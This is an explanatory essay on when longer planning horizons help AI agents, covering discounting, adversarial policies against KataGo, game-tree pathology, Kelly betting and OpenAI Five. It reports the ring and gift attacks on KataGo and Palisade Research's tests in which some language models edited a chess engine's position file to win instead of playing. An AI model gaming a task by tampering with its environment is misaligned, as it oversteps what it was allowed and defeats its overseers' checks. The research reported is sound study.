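An impatient agent may prefer a deal that leaves it with less wealth later. Suppose it has an annual discount factor of 0.8 and borrows 100 units from a patient agent with a discount factor of 0.96, agreeing to repay 110 a year later. The borrower values the repayment at 88 units today, so it gains 12. The lender values the repayment at 105.6 and gains 5.6. Both are better off by their own standards, even though the loan moves wealth to the patient agent.

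Every outcome of Blume and Easley's markets is Pareto optimal, which means no trader could do better by its own preferences and beliefs without another doing worse. Some traders still vanish, because they gave up consumption in the distant future for something they wanted more.

The spender in the first example has only 13% of the wealth after 50 years, but by then it has used 258 units while the saver has used none. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would value the saver's 1,147 units, 50 years away, at about 0.016 units today, so it would much rather have the 4 units the spender uses in the first year. If such an agent never wanted the later resources, it has lost only in the sense that its rival has more.

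The smaller share can still hurt an agent that continues to want things. In year 50 the saver is seven times as rich as the spender, so it can outbid the spender for land or electricity they both need. It could also pay for an attack the spender can't afford to resist.

An agent's impatience may also harm other people. Ramsey treats each family as a single decision-maker, but the descendants who live at subsistence didn't choose their ancestors' spending. Similarly, a company might tell its AI to maximise this quarter's profit even though it cares about its position in twenty years. The AI could meet its target every quarter and leave the company with a shrinking share of its market.

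## What if the rival acts outside the task the narrow AI was built for?

More patience or a deeper search doesn't add anything to an AI's description of the world. A chess engine can look dozens of moves ahead and still have no representation of the computer it runs on or the person who set up the match. If a rival wins by interfering with the computer, the engine loses because it is narrow, and a deeper search wouldn't have helped. The depth-2 program, however, took the baited pawn because its search was too shallow, and two more plies would have shown it the danger.

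A narrow AI can also lose to a rival that stays within the task. The rival can steer it into legal positions that its training hardly covered, so that it misjudges them however far ahead it plans.

### A champion that loses to a poor player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores the promising continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, which are roughly the positions KataGo examines before each move.

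Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't inspect the network's parameters. It started by playing at random against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

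The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

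Researchers repeated the training against this protected version of KataGo, and the new adversary learned a different trick. It also beat the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched far more than it needed to outplay any human.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, and more visits didn't help it. At 10 million visits, KataGo can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Extra search gave KataGo some protection, but it still lost most games to an opponent that examined a tiny fraction as many positions.

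The rival gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network misjudges whether such rings are safe. For most of the game it put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move.

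Human amateurs beat the adversary easily. If the adversary had won by planning better than KataGo, it should have beaten the amateurs too. KataGo has a blind spot that amateurs don't share, and the adversary can do little except exploit it.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games* records that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a head start of nine stones, which should make a professional almost unbeatable. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. A rival might therefore find a weakness in an AI it can study and exploit the same weakness in another AI that it has no access to.

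### Repairs that stop only the last attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The existing adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

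| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
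| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't make the capture it needs, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The mistake takes only two or three moves, and KataGo makes it even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The separately trained attack on the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096, but it had needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any one known attack took little computing power, while finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much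 as the defensive training. They think training against enough attacks might eventually produce a secure program.

A better network may also help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the estimated probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by the original attackers, and KataGo's earlier defences had also done well against old attacks. Training a new adversary against the combined network would be a stricter test.

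Tseng and colleagues also suggest training an agent against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made agents harder to exploit in another two-player game, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against each agent.

These attacks all targeted versions of KataGo from May 2024 or earlier. KataGo's training site has since added stronger networks, including one in March 2026, and they may be more or less vulnerable. KataGo is still very hard to beat in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and that even one win would have counted as a success. Shin wasn't confident he could do it again. Pelrine won while giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. He faced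 an older version, but the contrast suggests that exploiting a blind spot can help much more than ordinary skill.

Such blind spots can also appear in games simpler than Go. According to *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*, the training method behind AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, fails on a category of games. One is Nim, in which players take turns removing matchsticks until one of them can't move. Mathematicians have known an exact winning rule for Nim for more than a century.

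### Moves that the model does not contain

KataGo could at least represent the moves that beat it. A chess engine works in what *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) calls "a reduced, abstracted world." Its minimax search protects it only while the opponent is limited to legal chess moves. If the opponent can also tamper with the board, stop the program or bribe the organiser, even a perfect search of the chess game does not account for those actions.

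In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether language models would take such actions. It told them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they were, and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. For example, a model could edit the file that stored the position so that it was winning. Stockfish would then correctly evaluate its own side as lost, because it evaluates the position it receives and has no record of the moves that should have led to it.

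In the early results, OpenAI's o1-preview tried something like this in more than a third of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in about a tenth, although most attempts failed. Other models generally did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

It is debatable whether the models were cheating. They were told to win against a nearly unbeatable opponent and were able to edit the files, so a model could have treated the files as part of the puzzle. The rates of tampering also varied with the wording of the instructions and the version of the model, so they are a poor guide to how often an AI would break a rule it clearly understood. These criticisms matter less for Stockfish, which had no defence against the edits whether or not they counted as cheating. The tampering also doesn't show that the models planned further ahead than Stockfish, since one edit to one file could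 decide the game.

### When nobody has listed the better option

A business rival can act outside an AI's model without tampering with anything, by selling something the AI has never considered. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models a market in which every firm lets an AI choose its business model. Each AI has an "awareness frame" made up of a fixed list of possible business models, a list of outcomes it can record, and a set of theories that predict outcomes from business models. The lists can contain trillions of entries, and the AI can plan over any finite horizon.

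Each AI sees only the results of the business models it tries. Over time, its predictions of those results become almost perfect, and it settles on the choice that looks best. Its predictions about untried options may still be badly wrong, but it never collects the evidence that would correct them.

Patience helps with options that are on the list. Suppose a firm's current business model earns 10 a year. Another might earn 15 or only 6, and the AI can find out by trying it for a year. If it turns out well, the firm gains 5 in every year from now on, which is worth 5/(1−g) with a discount factor of g. If it turns out badly, the firm loses 4 once and switches back. With a probability p of success, the trial is worthwhile if

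5p/(1−g) > 4(1−p)

| Discount factor | Chance of success needed to justify a trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.8% |

A patient AI will therefore test long shots that a myopic one ignores. But neither AI assigns a probability of success, p, to a business model missing from its list of options, so no discount factor will make it try that model.

In the paper's example, a retailer's AI knows about selling cheaply and selling high quality. The AI might invent a combination of the two by itself, but it could not design shops for customer groups that disagree about what "high quality" means until managers noticed the disagreement and added it to the system. Such an addition restarts the AI's experiments and can put the firm ahead of its rivals.

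Managers may choose not to run a new round of experiments if their AI is already earning large, predictable profits, because the experiments may cost more than the managers expect to gain. This can protect other firms' narrow AIs for a while, though a newcomer with no profits to lose has less reason to hold back.

The model assumes that only people can notice that the frame is incomplete. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* supports this with a list of human advantages but leaves open whether they will last. One already looks dated. The paper cites a 2023 result that AI did far worse than people on the ARC puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. Solving unfamiliar puzzles is different from noticing a gap in one's own business plan, but a planner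 that could do both could widen its frame while its rival's stayed fixed.

### What breadth costs

A broader system usually has to give up some skill at the task. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* reports chess games between language models and a deliberately weakened Stockfish.

In the 2026 paper, the models chose from a list of candidate moves, so they didn't have to find legal moves themselves. With Stockfish set to a rating of 1320, roughly that of a casual club player, five of the six models tested did about as badly as picking from the list at random. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was competitive with Stockfish at 2200, which is still far below the engine's full strength.

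Narrow AIs are also still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 rating points over version 18, enough to score about 56% against it. A planner that takes the wider world into account would still lose to Stockfish if it were limited to legal chess moves and had no other advantage.

A broad planner can avoid much of this disadvantage by using a narrow system as a tool. It could run its own copy of Stockfish for the chess and use its general abilities for everything else. The two sides would then be about equal at chess, and the planner would still have options that the engine's owner might not have considered.

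Those options matter only if the planner can use them. If the organiser keeps the official position on a separate machine and rejects illegal moves, editing a file on the planner's own computer achieves nothing. Many narrow systems work behind barriers like these and may never face a move from outside their model. The barriers don't remove blind spots inside the task, since every move that beat KataGo was legal. The engine's safety also depends on people or other systems anticipating what a rival might try outside the task, because the engine can't do this itself.

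## When does a short horizon cost nothing, or even help?

Planning further ahead helps a player only if it leads to better choices. In some contests, the best choice for the next step is also the best for the long run, so looking further ahead gains a player nothing. In others, the planner does worse because its predictions are wrong or its investments take too long to produce a benefit.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

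As in the earlier chess example, a perfect evaluation function makes deeper search unnecessary. The mathematician Richard Bellman's equation explains why. It defines the value V of a position s in terms of the positions that can come next:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + g × Σₜ P(t | s, a) × V(t) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, g is the discount factor, and P(t | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to position t. V(t) already counts every reward that comes after t, assuming the best possible choices, so a player that knows V only has to work out the total in brackets for each action and pick the highest. McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026) states that a way of choosing actions is optimal if and only if it always picks an action with the highest total.

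In an earlier example, a player could take 3 points immediately or wait five steps for 10 points. With g at 0.9, the position one step along the waiting path is worth 6.56 points, which is equivalent to 5.9 points now. A player that knows that position's value will wait, even if it doesn't know what the five steps are.

Evaluation functions are rarely exact. If one is never wrong by more than e points, a standard result shows that the one-step player loses at most 2ge/(1−g), where g is the discount factor. This limit is 18e when g is 0.9. Looking five steps ahead with a correct model lowers it to about 12e. Most players would lose less than the limit.

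*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a short search with an evaluation function. In one simulated task, looking five steps ahead worked much better than looking one step ahead, so the evaluation function could not fully replace search. But looking nine steps ahead eventually worked no better than five.

Designers can also build long-term consequences into the reward. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) trains a short-horizon agent on rewards adjusted so that pursuing them also raises the original total. In its experiments, a standard learning algorithm failed when its horizon went beyond about 100 steps. At that limit, adjusting the rewards raised its average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. The adjusted rewards became harder to learn as the horizon got shorter, so someone still has to judge distant consequences.

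### Rounds that don't affect each other

Suppose a guard protects one of two warehouses each night, and a thief chooses one to rob. Warehouse A holds goods worth 2 points and warehouse B holds goods worth 1. The thief takes the goods if the guard is at the other warehouse, and the owner replaces them the next day. The guard loses whatever the thief gains.

If the guard chooses A at random two thirds of the time, the thief averages 2/3 of a point per night at either warehouse. The thief can't raise that average by studying years of records or planning for the next decade. The guard doesn't need to remember anything or predict what the thief will do. In any repeated zero-sum game where nothing carries over between rounds, the best random mix for a single round gives the same protection. No-regret learners also get this protection on average if the game runs long enough.

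The guard must choose in a way the thief can't predict. A guard that always went to the site of the last robbery would also have a short horizon, but the thief could alternate between the warehouses and succeed every night. A guard using the random mix can't take advantage of the thief's mistakes. If the thief always went to A, the guard could stop every robbery by staying there, but with the mix it would still lose 2/3 of a point per night on average.

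The protection disappears if a move changes what happens later. Suppose a successful robbery at B also gives the thief tools worth another 3 points on later nights. B is now worth 4 points, so the guard should protect it two thirds of the time, which would limit the thief to an average of 4/3 points per night. A guard that counts only tonight's losses will still spend two thirds of its nights at A. The thief can try to rob B every night and average 8/3 points, twice as much.

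Lloyd Shapley analysed such contests in *Stochastic Games* (1953), where the players' moves determine both the immediate payoff and the probabilities of moving to each possible next position. He proved that every position has a definite value when the game has some chance of stopping after each round, which works like discounting. To find the best move, a player uses Bellman's method with an opponent, adding the discounted value of the next position to each immediate payoff and then solving the result as if it were a single round. The guard can therefore keep looking one night ahead, as long as it counts B as worth 4 points.

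### Betting one round at a time

A gambler's rounds affect each other because each result changes how much money is available for the next bet. But the gambler can still pursue one sensible goal without planning ahead.

Suppose a bettor wins 60% of the time and each win pays as much as the stake. Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth after any number of rounds. After ten rounds, the average is about 6.2 times the starting amount, but only because the bettor has a 0.6% chance of winning every round and ending with 1,024 times the starting amount, and otherwise ends with nothing.

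Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked instead for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of its money and wins with probability p, the growth rate is

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 2p − 1, or 20% for a bettor who wins 60% of the time. The table shows what a bettor with 100 units would have after winning exactly 60% of the bets.

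| Stake each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 116 | 450 |
| 20% | 122 | 749 |
| 40% | 98 | 78 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A bettor that wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its final wealth can do so by maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth after the next round. The logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of starting wealth plus one term for each round, and the size of a bet affects only its own round's term. Ferguson proves in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* that this one-step rule remains optimal even if the odds change from round to round and earlier results carry information about later ones. A bettor that expects a near-certain win next week should therefore stake the same fraction of its wealth today as one that doesn't.

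The rule depends on the goal. Ferguson gives the example of a bettor who doesn't know the chance of winning and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first bet then has an even chance of winning, so a bettor who wants the highest average wealth after one round has no reason to make it. Over two rounds, betting everything is better, because a bettor who wins the first round has twice as much money to bet and has reason to think the odds are good. The average final wealth is 1.33 times the starting amount, compared with 1.17 for a bettor who sits out the first round.

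Kelly also assumed that the bettor can reinvest winnings. A bettor who can stake one dollar each week but never reinvest the winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. This is still a one-step rule, but with a different measure of success.

A fixed end date can favour a rival that wants only to finish ahead of a Kelly bettor. Suppose both bet on the same event, and the rival stakes 21% of its money instead of 20%. After one round, the rival is ahead 60% of the time, though only slightly. After ten rounds, the Kelly bettor is ahead 62% of the time, and it will eventually pull ahead if they keep playing.

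### Planning with an inaccurate model

Looking further ahead also gives a player more chances to misjudge what a plan is worth. Suppose a player can take 3 points now or follow one of 20 long plans, each worth 2 points. It estimates each plan's value with a typical error of 1 point. The best-looking plan will seem worth about 3.9 points on average, so the player will usually give up 3 points to get 2. A player that considered only the immediate reward would take the 3 points.

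*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that this is a form of overfitting, in which a learner mistakes random quirks in its data for real patterns. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the paper counts how many policies could turn out to be best. When the planning discount factor is 0 and the rewards are known, only one policy can be best. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best when the discount factor is close to 1. With so many candidates, a small amount of data can easily make the wrong one look best.

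They also prove a limit on how much a planner loses. Let d be the true discount factor, g the one it uses for planning, R the largest reward per step, and n the number of times it has tried each action in each state. With probability 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(d − g)R / [(1 − d)(1 − g)] + [2R/(1 − g)²] × √[log(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be best at g. The first part is the cost of a short horizon, and it vanishes when g equals d. The second is the cost of an inaccurate model. It shrinks as n grows, but raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it at least a hundred times larger.

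The formula is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for measuring it. If d is 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100R, yet the first part alone allows a loss of 90R when g is 0.9. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, building models of each from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions. The true discount factor was always 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning was much lower. It rose with the amount of data, but averaged no more than about 0.65 even with the most data.

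They found the same pattern in a tree search that had a correct model but could simulate only a limited number of continuations. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations per move rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A planner with plenty of data or computing power therefore has less reason to shorten its horizon.

A model that predicts the next step well can still predict the tenth badly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a program that learned to predict how a simple environment would change. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions produced the worst long plans. The versions also differed in how much recent history they used, so one-step accuracy may not explain the worse plans. Still, the result shows that a developer can't judge a planner by its short-term predictions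 alone.

A planner can use different horizons in different states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up in different states, then plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. This made learning significantly more efficient than it was with methods that don't adjust the horizon this way.

### Plans that need every step to work

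Suppose each step of a plan has a 90% chance of going as expected, and one surprise ruins the whole plan. A three-step plan works 73% of the time and a ten-step plan 35% of the time, so the longer plan is worth choosing only if its reward is at least 2.1 times as large. Some people conclude from figures like these that the real world is too unpredictable for long plans to have much value.

But planners can change their plans. If the planner recovers from 80% of surprises, each step succeeds 98% of the time, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

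| | Three-step plan works | Ten-step plan works | How much larger the ten-step reward must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning | 73% | 35% | 2.1 times |
| Recovers from 80% of surprises | 94% | 82% | 1.15 times |

If a surprise only forces the planner to repeat the step, the ten-step plan always succeeds eventually and takes about 11 steps on average. Many robots use this idea by planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first, then planning again from wherever they end up.

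Replanning helps less if mistakes are permanent or the planner notices them too late. An opponent can also cause surprises deliberately, so they may come at the worst possible moment.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Searching deeper can make a game program play worse, though most programmers in the 1970s assumed it always helped. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that there is an infinite class of games in which a minimax program with an imperfect evaluation function comes closer to choosing at random the deeper it searches, unless it reaches the end of the game.

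Minimax picks out extreme scores, and an extreme score may be an error. Suppose a program can move to five losing positions, and its evaluation function wrongly scores each as a win 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one position will look like a win 41% of the time. The same thing happens on the opponent's turns when the function scores winning positions as losses. After enough levels of search, all the available moves tend to receive the same score, and the program has to choose arbitrarily.

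Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tested this on a board where each square is a win for one player or the other. The players take turns cutting the board into equal strips and keeping one, until only one square is left, which decides the winner. The evaluation function counts the share of favourable squares left. In one version the winner of each square is set at random, and in the other, positions that follow from similar moves have similar strength. The table shows how often the program chose correctly between a winning and a losing move, with five choices per turn and seven moves left.

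| Search depth | Random squares | Related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

With random squares, each extra move of search made the program play worse until the search was deep enough to solve the game. With related squares, deeper search helped. Chess is more like the version with related squares, since one move usually leaves most of the position unchanged. Quick endings may also protect chess programs, because a search that reaches checkmate doesn't have to estimate anything.

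Searching further ahead can lead to worse decisions, but researchers disagree about how much this matters outside artificial games. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that the effect disappears once the mathematical model describes evaluation errors realistically. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) identifies situations where it occurs in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau) argues that every game both sides can win should contain some such situations. It also acknowledges that in all popular games, programs that search deeper have almost always played better. A chess program that stopped searching after one move to avoid this problem would play much worse overall.

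Newer search methods can also make worse choices when they search more. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied a method that samples many continuations and averages their results. They invented games in which a player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and varied the chance that each of the other moves would lose it. When every other move lost, more search made the program's choices worse in all the settings they tried. When only half of them did, the problem almost vanished.

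They also proved that in the most unforgiving games, more search can hurt even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. A program that explores too widely averages in results from moves no sensible player would make, so good and bad options start to look alike. A one-step player with the same perfect evaluation would never make a mistake. They found that about 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled were nearly as unforgiving as these games, but left open whether the effect occurs in real games.

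### Attacking before an investment pays off

A planner that invests for the future is weaker in the meantime. In the computer game *StarCraft*, players gather resources and spend them on workers, new bases or soldiers. A player can "rush" by neglecting its economy to build a few cheap soldiers and attack within the first few minutes. An opponent that spent its resources on a second base may have nothing to defend itself with.

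Suppose each side earns 10 units per minute. The attacker spends everything on soldiers. The investor spends its first three minutes of income on a second base, which doubles its income, and only then starts buying soldiers.

| Minute | Attacker's army | Investor's army |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 90 | 120 |

The attacker has the larger army until minute 6 and should attack well before then. If defending makes each soldier twice as effective, the attacker's opportunity ends at minute 4. If the attack fails, the attacker is left with half its rival's income, so it will probably lose later.

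A player that always builds the largest army it can have in the next few minutes will rush without any long-term plan. But its rush beats only a planner that invests too much too early. A better planner would send a scout, see that its rival has no second base, and buy some defenders before investing. It might also rush if it expected its rival to invest. The short horizon helps here because it happens to produce the right strategy against a particular opponent.

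### Short-sightedness as a commitment

A player can also benefit from a short horizon because of how its rival reacts. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator may gain by being unable to give way. The other side then has to choose between accepting the negotiator's terms and getting nothing. A negotiator can do this by sending an agent who has different goals or can't change their instructions.

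John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), applied this idea to companies. In the earlier market where the price is 1 minus the two firms' total output, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9 if neither looks ahead. Now suppose one owner pays its manager according to profit plus a bonus for every unit sold. If q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs and b is the bonus per unit, the manager maximises

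q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) + bq₁

The rival still maximises profit. When each firm gives its best reply to the other, the manager produces (1 + 2b)/3. With b at 1/4, this is 1/2, and the rival cuts its output to 1/4. Before the bonus is deducted, the first firm earns 1/8 and its rival 1/16, just as when a planner predicted its rival's response. Here the manager predicts nothing but wants to sell more, and the owner benefits because the rival knows this. Producing 1/4 is still the rival's best reply, however far ahead it plans.

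The advantage disappears if both owners offer a bonus. Each then offers 1/5 per unit, both firms produce 2/5, and each firm's profit falls to 0.08, 28% less than if neither had offered a bonus. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), studied managers whose pay depends on both profit and sales. They also found that owners encourage aggressive selling when firms compete by choosing quantities. When firms compete on price, owners prefer managers who care less about sales, because this makes it easier for both firms to keep prices high.

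A short horizon can also protect a player from threats. Suppose a planner demands 2 points now and threatens to destroy 5 of the player's points in the next round. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values the future loss at 4.5 points, so it hands over the 2 points, while a myopic player ignores the future loss and refuses. If carrying out the threat would leave the planner worse off, it has no reason to threaten a player it knows is myopic, unless it wants to frighten others.

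In both cases, short-sightedness helps only if the rival knows about it and believes that it won't change. An owner who could secretly rewrite the manager's contract would gain nothing from the bonus, because the rival would expect the manager to go back to maximising profit. A company that deploys an AI with a fixed sales target makes a credible commitment only if its competitors can verify the target. If the planner carries out its threat anyway, the myopic player loses the 5 points, which may matter a great deal to its owner.

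| Situation | A short horizon costs nothing or helps if | It becomes a disadvantage if |
|---|---|---|
| One-step search | The evaluation function is accurate | The rival can reach positions it misjudges |
| Repeated zero-sum game | Rounds are separate and choices unpredictable | Moves change later rounds |
| Repeated betting | The goal is the logarithm of wealth | The bettor has a goal that depends on later bets |
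| Inaccurate model | Data are scarce and errors build up | The planner gets more data or can replan |
| Deep game search | Nearby positions have unrelated values | Nearby positions are similar, or the search reaches the end |
| Early attack | It arrives before the investment pays off | The investor survives it |
| Commitment | The rival sees it, believes it and gives way | The rival doesn't know, or has committed too |

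## What have experiments with game-playing programs shown?

A longer horizon can help or hurt, so researchers can find out how much it matters in a complicated contest only by experiment. Games are convenient for this because they can copy a program, change how far ahead the copy looks or how much weight it gives to later rewards, and measure the difference over thousands of games.

### One agent trained with five horizons

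In the computer game *Dota 2*, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Players gather gold to buy items that strengthen their heroes, so a team often has to choose between collecting gold now and taking ground that will matter later. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019, chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a typical game of about 45 minutes. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in a version limited to 17 of the usual 117 heroes.

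OpenAI Five didn't search through possible continuations while it played. A neural network turned what it observed directly into an action, so any foresight had to come from training. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the training horizon in seconds of game time:

H = T/(1 − g)

The horizon in seconds is the usual 1/(1−g) steps multiplied by T, the game time between actions, which is about 0.133 seconds. A horizon of 180 seconds, or 1,350 steps, requires a discount factor g of 0.99926, rounded to 0.9993 in the paper.

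Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with five different horizons. They chose a skilled agent because they didn't expect beginners to plan far ahead. The copy that stayed at 180 seconds served as the comparison, since any copy might improve just from the extra training.

| Horizon | Discount factor | Weight of a reward five minutes away |
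|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.99704 | 0.1% |
| 90 seconds | 0.99852 | 4% |
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 19% |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 43% |
| 720 seconds | 0.99981 | 66% |

The longer the horizon, the more often the agent beat the version its training had resumed from. The gains shrank at long horizons, but the agents kept improving up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes.

This is unusually direct evidence that a longer horizon can help, because the agents started with identical skills and trained with different discount factors. But the experiment doesn't isolate planning, because changing the discount factor changes everything an agent learns afterwards. An agent with a longer horizon may also have become better at fighting or at judging who was ahead. All five agents were also measured by their results against the same earlier version, so the results don't show whether the 12-minute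 agent could exploit the 45-second agent's particular mistakes.

OpenAI rewarded the agents for collecting resources and killing enemy heroes as well as for winning, so even an agent with a 45-second horizon had a reason to do things that usually lead to victory much later.

To see how much these extra rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues trained an agent with a one-hour horizon and rewarded it only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the usual rewards and a 180-second horizon. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a hand-written program scored about 100 and the version that beat Team OG scored 254. It played the early game poorly but learned to coordinate fights late in the game. The long horizon meant that the final result counted when the agent learned from its early decisions, but it still had to work out which of thousands of actions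 had led to that result.

Past a certain point, the quality of training mattered more than the length of the horizon. OpenAI gradually raised OpenAI Five's horizon to 840 seconds, while changing the game version and the network more than twenty times. The company then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final setup, but raised its horizon only to 360 seconds. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues concluded that raising the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important in the end.

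### From early fights to longer plans

Early in training, OpenAI Five looked for large fights instead of building up resources. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but an opponent that avoided those fights could get far ahead, and the agent had no way to recover. Later in training, it gathered resources when it was behind and fought when it was ahead.

OpenAI (2018) described a version that repeatedly gave up the area where its own heroes could safely collect gold to control the opponent's safe area. Professional players had adopted this tactic only a few years before. OpenAI had recently raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it said increased the half-life of rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. By the formula above, these discount factors give horizons of about 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes. The agent was also improving in general, so the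 longer horizon may explain only part of the change in its play.

The final agent readily used up items and abilities that took a long time to recharge, while human players tended to save them for a better opportunity. Either people were saving them too much, or the agent played well enough in other ways that the waste didn't matter.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small separate networks to read the memory that OpenAI Five carried from one action to the next and predict events such as which building a hero would attack. The predictions reached further ahead as OpenAI Five became more skilled, and the researchers found evidence that it planned 30 to 90 seconds in advance. In a game against Team OG, their method predicted an attack on a tower 27 seconds before OpenAI Five's heroes approached it. When an enemy hero came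 to defend the tower, the prediction disappeared.

The memory might contain enough information to predict an attack even if the agent had no plan to make one, just as a spectator who sees five heroes gathering near a tower can guess what will happen next. The result is still notable because training traced errors back through only 16 actions, or 2.1 seconds of play. The network's estimate of the value of its position had to account for everything after that, much as V does in Bellman's equation.

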